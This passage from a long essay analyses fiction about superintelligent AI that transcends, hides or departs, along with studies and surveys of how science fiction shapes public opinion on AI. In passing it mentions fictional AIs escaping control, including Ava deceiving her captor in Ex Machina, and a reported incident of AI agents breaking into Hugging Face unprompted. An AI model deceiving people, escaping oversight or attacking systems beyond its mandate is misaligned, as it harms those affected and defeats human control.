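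The superior minds in Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table" are metahumans, people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, rather than machines. Chiang (2000) wrote it for the journal *Nature* as an editorial from a future scientific journal, which has not received a report of original research for 25 years. Metahumans now do all the important science and share it by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* notes that Chiang renamed the story "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection. The story belongs in this section because Chiang works out in more detail than the other writers what people might do all day in the presence of minds they cannot understand.

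Some of his scientists give up. Others turn to hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts, and study cryptic translations of metahuman papers. Experiments have confirmed one of their interpretations of ten-year-old work on tissue compatibility. Another group takes metahuman devices apart to understand them rather than copy them. A third observes metahuman laboratories from a distance and argues about the strange neutrinos coming from a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. Their portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman product, and they don't fully understand how it works.

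The editor insists that none of this is a defeat. Humans are "in no danger of assimilation or extinction", the editor writes, because goods are abundant and there is no evidence that metahumans compete with anyone. The editor also sees a reason for humans to keep doing research, since they might look for a treatment that raises an adult mind to metahuman level by gradual steps, which metahumans might never think to explore. Readers can take this at face value or as an attempt to sound more confident than the editor feels. The reassurance about competition comes from people who cannot read what the metahumans write to each other, and it would stop being true if the metahumans came to want something that humans have.

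### Writing a mind cleverer than its author

None of these works spends much time inside the superior mind, and one practical reason is that such a mind is hard to write. In the 1960s, Vinge sent a story about a superintelligent character to John W. Campbell, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong's *Vinge's Law* reprints Vinge's account of the letter and the moral he drew from it, "Keep your supermen offstage". He thought the alternatives were to show them as children, in disguise, or when they were senile, as a television comedy had done.

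The moral follows because an author has to think of whatever a brilliant character does next, and an author who could do that reliably would be just as brilliant. LessWrong compares this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play chess equally well by making those moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes fiction and arguments about AI risk, turned this into the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

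Writers can make a character seem somewhat smarter than they are. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* lists three methods that Yudkowsky describes: the author can plant a useful tool several chapters before the character needs it, set only problems the character can solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. An author can also spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, but the novelist Larry Niven observed that this makes a fast mind much easier to portray than a deep one. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weakly superhuman" and thought that much speculation about superintelligence went no further. The Powers are supposed to be strongly superhuman, and these methods don't work for them.

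Authors get rid of superintelligent characters or keep them away from the reader. In the essay *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang traces this habit back to the book he is discussing, J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which he says most people regard as the first fiction about superhuman intelligence. Beresford's boy genius dies before he can do much. In two later stories, geniuses who plan to conquer humankind die or regress before they can try. Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) includes superhumans who have had little effect on history because they prefer to stay hidden, which Chiang considers a workable but less interesting solution. He adds that the machine singularity has since largely replaced the gifted individual as science fiction's way of imagining superintelligence.

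A writer can leave out the singularity itself. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the characters in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) pass it in suspended animation and emerge after the rest of humanity has apparently transcended. Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) well after the event. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said that in technically careful science fiction, readers can often see where the author has added something to keep the background intelligible, such as having superhuman minds "forcibly held offstage". He called the zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* a "gimmick" of this sort.

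Vinge believed that a real singularity would be unknowable, so the mystery in his novel partly reflects his beliefs. But he would have needed the zones, or something like them, whatever he believed, because he wanted to write about starships and people. Much the same is true of the other authors. Gibson gives his merged AI a few evasive lines, and Oshii ends his film just as the new being is about to act. Asimov has Calvin guess at the Machines' thoughts. An author who implies that a character's plans are beyond us doesn't need to have any in mind, and the audience can't tell whether the author does.

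James Wallace Harris, who writes the blog Classics of Science Fiction, thinks Campbell's objection is silly. In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), he points out that Campbell's magazine described space travel decades before NASA existed. People can work out a lot about how a dog perceives the world without knowing what it is like to be one, and Harris thinks writers could likewise describe a superior mind by what it perceives and how it uses those perceptions. He is right that a mind can be described from outside, and Asimov does something close to this when he shows the Machines only through their effects on steel and canals. But Harris finds only modest cases easy to imagine, such as the genetically engineered people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, who get ahead because they need less sleep. He finds the god-like humans in Clarke's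 novels "almost impossible to imagine", which is roughly Campbell's point.

### The expectations these stories invite

Someone who took *Neuromancer* as a forecast would expect an advanced AI to have no hardware that anyone could find. They would also expect governments to control AI only until it escapes into the network, after which inspectors and off switches would be useless. Real AI runs on chips and needs buildings and power lines, all of which can be found, so this expectation could lead people to give up on controlling it too early. Even in the stories, the AIs sometimes have a physical location. Gibson's start out in Berne and Rio, and McQuarrie's ends up on a drive.

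"The Evitable Conflict" and the *Hyperion* novels suggest that an AI may already be in charge. This belief is hard to dislodge, because a competent secret ruler would leave few signs, and a believer can treat any minor failure, such as a delayed canal, as one of them. A believer who sides with Calvin might be content to let the machines keep ruling, while one who remembers Gladstone might want to destroy the network almost regardless of the harm.

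A weak player facing Deep Blue could not predict its next move but could predict with some confidence who would win. Similarly, according to LessWrong, people may be able to predict that a mind cleverer than ours will reach its goals without being able to predict how. This argument doesn't support the broadest conclusion readers might draw from the Powers and the metahumans, which is that nothing can be known about a superintelligence and there is no point in preparing for one. The stories don't fully support it either. Vinge's characters know that the Blight will keep expanding, although they can't follow its thinking, and Chiang's scientists have deciphered some metahuman biology.

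Like the rival readings of *Her*, these are interpretations of the works, not findings about audiences. A study of audiences would have to separate the three expectations. If researchers asked only whether people fear a "hidden" AI, they would group people who think such an AI already runs the economy with people who think it could never be found.

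## How common these images are in film, fiction and the press

*Her*, *Neuromancer* and the other works described so far are a handful of famous examples, so they cannot show how often audiences encounter a machine mind that leaves or hides. That frequency matters most for cultivation, which depends on repetition.

Several researchers have counted or classified fictional AIs. None set out to study transcendence, so their results are relevant to it only if their categories can include it.

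### How many stories there are

Fiction about AI in general is common. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data and culture newsletter Stat Significant, uses a statistical model to estimate that AI features in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, after one rise in the 1980s and another from the 2010s. The estimate covers any robot or sentient virtual assistant, and most of these are not transcendent superintelligences.

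Other totals depend heavily on what the researcher accepts as AI. According to SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 results in 2020. Nadine Hammele, who wrote a book on AI in feature films, then narrowed the field to Western productions and left out documentaries, cyborgs and robotic beings from other planets. Her rules exclude *Ghost in the Shell* both because it is Japanese and because it is about a cyborg. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the same database for films about robots and AI and ended up with 113. Calculating what percentage of AI films end in a departure would require choosing among these definitions, and stories of transcendence are often borderline cases, in which machines merge with people or aliens turn into machines.

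### Looking for departures

The best-known classification is in Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), which surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will fulfill their desires, but fear that humans will then have no use for one another. They also hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will turn on them. Whether the hope or the fear prevails depends on who has control.

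*Her* is among the works Cave and Dihal cite, and the middle of the film fits the third pair well, since Theodore gets a perfect companion and neglects people. The ending does not fit. Samantha's departure isn't an uprising, because she takes nothing from anyone, and it sends people back to each other, which is the reverse of the fear in the third pair. A researcher could stretch redundancy from losing a job to no longer being worth a machine's time, but that would put Samantha's departure in the same category as stories about factory robots, and a count of that category could not separate them. In any case, Cave and Dihal wanted to map the themes, so their work does not show how often each one appears.

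For *Untold AI* (2018), a series on his blog about interfaces in science fiction, the designer Chris Noessel tagged about 120 films and television shows with their "takeaways", meaning what each implies people should do about AI now. He built the list as he went, ending with 35 takeaways, and ranked them by how common they were. The most common was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the idea that evil people will use AI for evil ends. The idea that AI will try to eliminate humans ranked 14th.

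Noessel's list of shows includes *Her*, but none of his takeaways is about an AI that leaves. The nearest, that humans will be immaterial to AI and its goals, came 15th in *Untold AI*. He was free to add categories, but the gap may reflect his method rather than the rarity of departures on screen. He dropped an early category for AIs that used to be human because he could not see what anyone should do about them, and a story in which the AI simply goes away gives viewers equally little to act on. He also did the tagging alone and calls it "much more of a craft than a science".

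Peiro and colleagues did their first sorting with a program called Alceste, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They ran it on plot synopses of their 113 films, 565 pages in all, and then named the groups themselves. The largest, which they called "antagonist", has 27% of the text the program could classify and contains words like "grab", "door", "shoot" and "gun". The group they called "support", which is mostly *Star Wars*, has another 22%. These are shares of text, not of films, so a long chase counts for more than a brief departure. Even if several films ended with the machine departing, each synopsis would cover this in a few lines, probably in different words, and the program would be unlikely to group these passages together.

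### Looking for hidden machines

Hidden-machine stories are slightly more common. One of the smaller groups that Peiro and colleagues found, "rule", makes up 12% of the classified text and involves a system that directs people's lives. Its main examples are the *Matrix* films, in which most people don't know that machines rule them, and *Eagle Eye*, in which an AI gives the characters orders by voice. The group therefore mixes secret and open control, and the *Matrix* films dominate it so much that "matrix" is among its typical words.

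*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers mainly books. Experts from Japan's association of science-fiction writers helped choose 115 fictional AIs, 93 of which first appeared in novels. Of the 115, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Two experts rated the AIs on features such as friendliness, learning ability, physical presence, human shape and network connection, and their ratings agreed closely. A clustering method then sorted the AIs into 46 humanlike characters, 26 "buddies" (vehicles and equipment that work alongside people, including HAL 9000), 25 pieces of "infrastructure" and 18 simple machines.

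The infrastructure group includes Gibson's Wintermute. On a scale from 0 to 1, its members average 0.98 for connection to a network, while no other group scores above 0.11. They average 0.61 for physical presence, compared with more than 0.9 for the rest. All of them date from 1970 or later, as expected, since writers first had to know about computer networks. But the group also includes Skynet from the *Terminator* films, which the characters notice easily. The ratings describe how a machine is built, but not whether the characters can find it or follow its thinking. They also omit where the machine is when the story ends, so they cannot be used to identify stories in which it departs.

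The experts chose the 115 AIs for variety and influence, and kept only the original where several were alike, so the 25 that are infrastructure don't show that about a fifth of fictional AIs are. Across the whole set, Osawa and colleagues found that AIs with less physical presence and more network connection tended to rank higher on a scale the researchers labeled "intelligence" and lower on one they labeled "humanity". Stories in which a machine transcends and departs take this pattern to its limit, so readers could come to associate high intelligence with having no body without ever reading such a story.

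Noessel's list comes closest to measuring how common minds beyond human understanding are on screen. "AI will be truly alien", by which he means hard to understand or communicate with, came 34th out of 35. A superintelligence that influences people through its control of money, a little like Asimov's Machines, came 31st. Noessel doubts that film and television have ever shown a proper superintelligence, because the human characters keep outthinking it. These rankings suggest that incomprehensible machines are rare on screen, but they rest on one man's judgment in 2018 and don't cover novels.

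How often fiction depicts transcendence therefore remains unmeasured. Close readings can't fill the gap. *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026), for example, examines four hand-picked films, one of them *Her*, and the share of such a small, selective sample that depicts transcendence can't be used to estimate the share in fiction generally.

### Why screens favor bodies and fights

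There are still reasons to expect transcendence to be uncommon, especially in film. The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gathered more than 150 experts at four workshops in 2017 and 2018. The participants concluded that popular English-language stories usually give AI a human form and make the future either wonderful or terrible. This was their judgment, and the report is not presented as a systematic review. However, one analysis discussed at the workshops used more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Subtitles record only what is spoken, so this analysis would largely miss a machine that ruled without anyone mentioning it.

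The report's explanations are more helpful here than its generalizations. Film and television need bodies to show on screen, and an actor's is the easiest to use. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a perfect world does. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier hits. A mind without a body is hard to film, and one that leaves peacefully provides little conflict. In *Her*, Jonze dealt with the lack of a body by giving Samantha a voice and keeping the camera on Theodore. Novelists don't need actors or a large budget, which may be why so many of the transcendent minds in earlier sections come from books, and why a count of films would probably understate how often science fiction readers encounter them.

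The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, whose author has written a book on the subject, finds that the fear of AIs rebelling has stayed "remarkably consistent" while its setting moved from the Cold War to video games and the internet. Noessel's useful servants complicate that finding, since a viewer could watch a good deal of science fiction and mostly see robots doing what they are told. Rebellion and obedience are both better candidates for cultivation, in which repeated exposure shapes beliefs, than AIs departing.

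### Strong and weak stories about AI

Audiences also meet stories about AI outside fiction. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) divides stories about AI, fictional or not, into two types. Strong narratives give machines humanlike or superhuman faculties, as in tales of conscious robots, wars between humans and machines, and forecasts of superintelligence or the singularity. Weak narratives are about systems with limited abilities, such as voice assistants and translation software, and their effects on people's lives. Strong narratives are mostly found in science fiction and weak ones in journalism, but there are plenty of exceptions. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is a weak narrative about a voice assistant. In the same year, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told his colleagues that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which was a strong narrative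 about a real product.

Bory and colleagues think that scholars and the public pay too much attention to strong narratives, and their distinction between strong and weak narratives could be used to check this. It would not help to count departures, because Samantha and the Terminator both belong to strong narratives. Hidden machines appear in both kinds. Wintermute belongs to a strong narrative, but people also make up theories about why an app shows them one thing and not another, because they can't see how the software works. Those theories are weak narratives, and making them up is probably more common than reading Gibson.

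### The Terminator in the newspapers

Press pictures of AI seem to follow films about uprisings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats from advanced technology, has complained about this for years. Its director of futures, Emilia Javorsky, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first raised the subject of AI risk, all the press coverage of its work "had a Terminator in it". This is her recollection rather than a count, and she has an interest in the matter, since a killer robot makes the institute's concerns look like a film plot. But the Royal Society report also calls the Terminator the image of choice for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. It attributes this to deadlines and the need for advertising income, which push editors towards a small stock of familiar pictures.

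Another standard picture is the humanoid robot in white plastic, whose features the report describes as visibly Caucasian. Picture libraries also offer glowing brains and heads made of blue light, which are closer to transcendence because they show a mind without a machine. Bory and colleagues cite research finding that journalists in the 1950s and 1960s already described computers as "intelligent brains" that were mysterious and frightening. A reader may take a glowing brain to mean a mind that has escaped matter, or just that the article is about thinking. Without a count of how often editors choose these pictures and some evidence of how readers interpret them, it would be rash to assume that they regularly present readers with the idea of transcendence.

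The institute has also tried to increase the supply of hopeful stories about AI by sponsoring contests for them. The entries that Scientific American describes feature an AI that distributes goods fairly and programs that argue for peace. In one, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet so that nature can recover, and it continues to work for people.

### Films as explanations in 2026

ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (July 2026), a viewing guide by two Associated Press critics, called *The Terminator* "perhaps the preeminent cinematic vision" of a world heading for AI rule. Some of the text appears to date from the 2023 actors' strike, which suggests that the same examples still seemed relevant three years later.

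After a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, NPR's *Cineplexity* devoted an episode to what people could learn about the moment from films about killer AI. The journalists Scott Detrow and Geoff Brumfiel discussed *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *2001*. They did not mention *Her* or any other film in which the AI leaves. The *Terminator* films had come to feel like real warnings to Detrow.

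Brumfiel used *Ex Machina* differently. In that film a robot named Ava wins a young programmer's trust, escapes and leaves him locked in to die, and Brumfiel said the ending makes viewers realize they never knew what she was thinking. He compared this with a recent incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Both cases unnerved him because nobody can be sure how such systems work or what they will do. The comparison shows how a film about a robot with a body can express the central idea of a hidden-machine story. It also crosses the line that Bory and colleagues draw, because Brumfiel uses a conscious robot to explain something existing software did.

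Two items from two outlets are only examples, and a proper sample of the year's coverage might look different. But they suggest that a researcher who classified news stories by film title would record *Ex Machina* as an uprising and miss Brumfiel's point about unreadable minds.

### What reaches the audience

A better count would record where the machine is at the end of the story and whether the characters can detect and understand it, but it would still measure only what writers and editors supply. *Untold AI* gives every title equal weight, and Noessel admits that audiences have probably spent far more time with Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* who wants to be human, than with the villain of a single *Avengers* film. Weighting titles by ticket sales or viewing hours would correct for some of this difference, but people can watch a film without taking much from it.

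Media scholars distinguish the meaning that makers encode in a work from the one that audiences decode. This difference affects how *Her* is counted. Most coders would presumably classify it as a departure, but a viewer who agrees with Clute that the systems may still be watching would classify it as a hidden-machine story. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they expect, as Cave and colleagues did when they asked the British public about the four hopes and four fears.

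## What surveys find about science fiction and opinion on AI

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned the four hopes and four fears into eight one-sentence predictions. They surveyed 1,078 people in the UK, weighted the answers to match the national population, and showed the predictions to the 85% who had heard of AI. This group said whether they had come across each prediction in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table counts only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

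| Prediction | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| AI transforms medicine so people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
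| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| People prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| AI makes people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Only two prospects, an easier life and a longer life, excited more people than they worried. A perfect friend, roughly what Theodore gets in *Her*, was meant to be one of the hopes but worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

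The prediction that computers will become more powerful than people represents the fear of an uprising, but its wording doesn't mention rebellion. A respondent could have called it likely while picturing either the Terminator or Samantha in *Her*, who outgrows Theodore and leaves. The 30% who thought it likely therefore expect machines to surpass humans, but not necessarily to rebel.

The four predictions that most people had heard were also the four that most people thought likely. People may judge a future more likely when an example comes to mind easily, or they may hear more about things that really are likely, such as computers taking over chores. Cave and colleagues did not ask how much science fiction anyone watched, so their survey can't separate these explanations. They found that 48% of men and 39% of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, and they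 suggest the difference arises because writers and studios have mostly aimed science fiction at boys and young men.

### What people think of first

Few people mention a film when surveyed about AI. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*) asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers", and 11% named or described an AI from science fiction. *The Terminator* was the most common, mentioned by 35 people, followed by *I, Robot*, mentioned by 15. HAL came up ten times. *Her* was not among the most common titles.

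In the British survey, 622 people explained AI as they would to a friend, and 14 mentioned fiction. More people than these numbers show probably had films in mind, since most of the American answers were a word or a short phrase, and some of the 554 people who mentioned robots may have been picturing a film robot. The numbers are still much lower than one would guess from Vicsek and Pinter's interviews in Budapest, where *Terminator* was the first thing many students pictured.

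Heavier viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a fictional AI, but the published odds ratio overstates the effect. Brewer and colleagues report an odds ratio of 10.02 with a regression coefficient of .28. In this kind of regression, the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, which here is about 1.32. Each step up the four-step viewing scale therefore went with odds about a third higher, not ten times higher. The 10.02 looks like the Wald statistic printed in the wrong place. Dividing .28 by its standard error of .09 and squaring the result gives 9.7, and rounding could explain the difference.

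People report more images from fiction when a survey gives them a list to choose from. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020 and let them tick as many images of AI in entertainment as they liked. The most common choice was helpful robots (647 people), followed by killer robots (527), while 382 people chose a disembodied voice. When asked whether they tended to think of AI as having a body, 51% said it depended on the context, 19% said no, 16% said yes, and the rest were unsure.

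Film and television usually give AI a body, but most of these viewers had not concluded that AI needs one. This removes only a small obstacle to imagining a transcendent AI, because people can still think of an AI without a humanlike body as a device in one place, such as a smart speaker.

### Whether viewers support AI more or less

Brewer and colleagues resurveyed 1,205 of their original 1,936 respondents in late September 2020. Both times, they asked about support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Because they had two scores for each of these people, they could test whether those who watched more science fiction in March had changed their minds more by the fall.

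They had not, at least on average. Each step up the viewing scale went with a change of .02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither viewing nor naming a fictional AI predicted support in March. But people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about a third of a point further towards support than those who hardly followed it.

The average conceals some variation. The link between viewing and opinion depended on how much people followed technology news and how much they talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. According to the published coefficients, each step up the viewing scale went with a change in support of

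0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk,

where news and talk each run from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone who follows the news daily and never discusses technology, this comes to +0.20 per step, or 0.6 points between the lightest and heaviest viewers. For someone who discusses technology daily and ignores the news, it comes to −0.25 per step. At the average levels of both, it is about 0.01, which is why viewing seems to make no difference overall.

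Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favorable to AI at the time, helped fans dismiss the menacing machines and take the friendly ones seriously. Menacing machines may also be more fun to talk about, so conversation would keep them in mind. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not record which films people watched or what they said about them. The three combinations they tested explained less than 1% of the differences in opinion. If the favorable news was responsible, the pattern could be different now that coverage and opinion have changed.

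None of this is specific to transcendence. The survey would have recorded a regular viewer the same way whether they had spent the year watching *Star Trek* or the *Matrix* films. It also measured support for AI, which is an attitude rather than an expectation, so a viewer could come to expect machines to leave the Earth without becoming more or less supportive of AI.

### Whether people find screen AI realistic

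Nader and colleagues asked how realistically 15 individual titles portrayed AI. For *Her*, 54% of respondents called the portrayal realistic and 31% called it unrealistic. Only *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, was rated realistic by a larger share. The share was 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*.

The score for *Her* doesn't show whether people find the departure at the end believable, because the question covered the whole portrayal. For most of the film, Samantha is a voice assistant who reads email and makes conversation, which would have seemed fairly close to real products in 2020. Respondents who found that realistic but the departure absurd had no way to say so. A second question, about how positive each portrayal was, has the same problem. For *Her*, 29% said positive, 14% negative and 45% a mix of both, but these figures don't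 separate opinions of the ending from opinions of the rest of the portrayal.

The researchers also report that people who thought entertainment media generally represent AI realistically were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world than people who found the portrayals unrealistic. In the first group, 108 of 455 people (24%) held this belief, compared with 33 of 175 (19%) in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 1.34.

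Nader and colleagues report a p-value of .005 for this comparison, but that value doesn't match the four numbers. A standard chi-square test on them gives 1.73 and a p-value of about .19, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five.

The likely explanation is that the test included people whom the table omits. Another 592 respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that screen AI is realistic. In the whole survey, 228 people ticked "take over the world" as something AI can do, so 87 of these 592 must have (15%). With them included, the differences among the three groups are statistically significant. But the undecided respondents ticked every option less often. Only 43% of them said AI could replace human jobs, compared with 54% of those who found screen AI realistic and 69% of those who found it unrealistic. They may have ticked takeover less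 often only because people without a view on films also tend not to have a view on AI.

Other differences were much larger. Among people who gave a definite answer, 42% of those who found on-screen AI realistic thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, by 83% to 64%. If films mainly taught people to fear AI, we would expect this group to be less optimistic.

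However, it is hard to say which belief came first. People judge whether *Her* is realistic by comparing it with what they already think AI can do. Someone who could imagine loving a machine before seeing the film would probably find Theodore convincing. Nader and colleagues also asked where people got their information about AI, a question that depends less on such judgments. The 560 people who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

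### Support for leaving the body

Of the four surveys, the one on mind uploading comes closest to transcendence. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how much they supported developing mind uploading and how likely they thought it was to be developed. They asked the same questions about terraforming, or making other planets fit for humans to live on.

People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. Support was scored from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.72, slightly on the side of opposition. Each step up a four-point scale of viewing frequency was associated with a score .27 points higher, after allowing for factors such as age, gender, religion and how absorbed people felt while watching. With all other factors at their averages, the predicted score is about 1.4 for people who hardly ever watch science fiction and about 2.2, slightly in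 favor, for people who watch it nearly every day.

Watching science fiction did not directly predict thinking that mind uploading was likely. People who felt more absorbed in science fiction thought it slightly more likely, by .09 points per step on a scale from 0 to 3. Heavier viewers also reported more absorption, which produced a small indirect link between viewing and expectation, but its confidence interval (.001 to .13) barely excluded zero. The direct and indirect links combined were not statistically significant.

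The evidence for transportation, the feeling of being immersed in a story, is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers measured it. They asked only people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month how immersed they felt, and gave everyone else a zero. The score therefore partly reflects whether a person watches science fiction regularly. Asking people about one particular film would avoid this problem.

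Science news was a better predictor than science fiction. Each step up the scale for following science news predicted an increase of .42 points in support for mind uploading and .29 in its perceived likelihood. News was also a better predictor than fiction in the 2020 panel, although the two surveys asked about different technologies in different ways.

Mind uploading resembles transcendence more closely in some stories than in others. It is similar to the end of "The Last Question", where people leave their bodies and their minds fuse with the computer. It has little in common with *Her*, where the humans stay behind in their bodies and nobody offers them a choice. An uploaded mind would also still need a computer. The survey suggests that science fiction fans are more open to people giving up their bodies, but it doesn't measure whether they expect an AI to give up its hardware.

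### Why fans may differ before they watch anything

A general liking for technology could explain some of the link between watching science fiction and supporting mind uploading. The researchers acknowledge that influence could run in either direction, though they doubt that many people feel strongly enough about uploading to choose films because of it. That is a reasonable argument against attitudes causing viewing, but it doesn't rule out a general liking for technology, which the survey did not measure directly.

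Age and gender could have a similar effect. Younger people and men were more optimistic about AI in the survey by Nader and colleagues. If they also watch more science fiction, a simple comparison would make it seem that the films caused their optimism. Researchers can adjust for age and gender. Questioning the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, removes more of the problem because it also accounts for people's initial opinions. But fans' opinions might still have changed differently from other people's for reasons unrelated to science fiction. Also, 38% of the original sample did not take part the second time.

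Recruitment can also introduce selection bias. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, advertised their questionnaire on Reddit forums, including some for science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts. They received 121 responses, 41 of them from people with doctorates, and 113 respondents said science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly. This figure can't be generalized to the public, because forum members who volunteer for a survey about science fiction are unusually likely to think it matters. Respondents also can't know what they would think of AI without science fiction. Random assignment avoids both problems, which is why researchers such as Bingaman and colleagues, and Young and Carpenter, have also run experiments.

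### A review that blames fiction for fear

In their systematic review *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) concluded that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI" and make people less willing to adopt it. That conclusion is far more definite than any of the surveys discussed above supports. For the review, which appeared in a journal issue dated March 2025, they searched five databases and screened 1,650 studies. Most of the text says they kept eight, but the abstract and the table say nine.

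Few of those studies could support the conclusion. One, by Cave and Dihal, classified 300 works but did not study their audiences. Another analyzed how 292 Chinese and American news articles described AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A third is about teaching ethics through science fiction, and a fourth is a philosophy book, although the reviewers' rules excluded books.

The most relevant survey is a 2017 one by Liang and Lee, which found that Americans with more exposure to science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The correlation was .06, which means that exposure can account for less than half of one percent of the differences in fear. Bo and colleagues call the association modest, but they also list a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics with what appear to be findings from the same survey. A reader of their table would therefore think that two studies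 had found the link.

The reviewers also report Nader and colleagues' findings selectively. They say that people who learn about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times more likely to believe it could take jobs or carry out surveillance, but leave out that the figures for people who learn about it from the news were slightly higher, at 1.45 and 1.57. They also leave out that entertainment had no significant link with believing in an AI takeover. The review does not include the panel study by Brewer and colleagues, which found no overall link between viewing and support, although a peer-reviewed journal published it within the years the reviewers searched.

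The surveys can be reconciled even if fiction has only a small effect. Liang and Lee measured fear, and a person can be a little more afraid of robots because of films while still wanting governments to fund AI research. Bo and colleagues call the results mixed and the relationship complex, which summarizes the evidence better than their headline conclusion does. Even if that conclusion were right, it would apply to stories with hostile machines, and none of the studies in the review tested how departure stories affect viewers.

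### Opinion on superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

Three of the four surveys are from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots made AI part of daily life. Americans have since become fairly pessimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. A YouGov (2026) survey a few weeks later found that 64% of respondents had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

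According to Gallup (2026), attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Cultivation is unlikely to explain such a quick change, since a person's lifetime viewing changes little in a year. News and people's own experience of AI seem more likely causes.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Most also thought developers should never build expert-level AI, or should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and the phrase "without proper safeguards" makes it easier to agree that harm is likely.

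In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is useful only if people can still reach the machine, so these voters seem to be imagining one that stays within reach, though some may want the switch because they fear the machine will leave.

None of these results is about films or about an AI that departs. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but they were probably thinking of moral boundaries rather than the boundary of the physical world.

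*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) has the widest set of questions, with 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. In the survey, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, each rated 15 statements chosen at random. About 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each statement, so the experts' averages are rough. Average answers could range from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

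| Within ten years, AI... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| explains its decisions | 0 | +30 |
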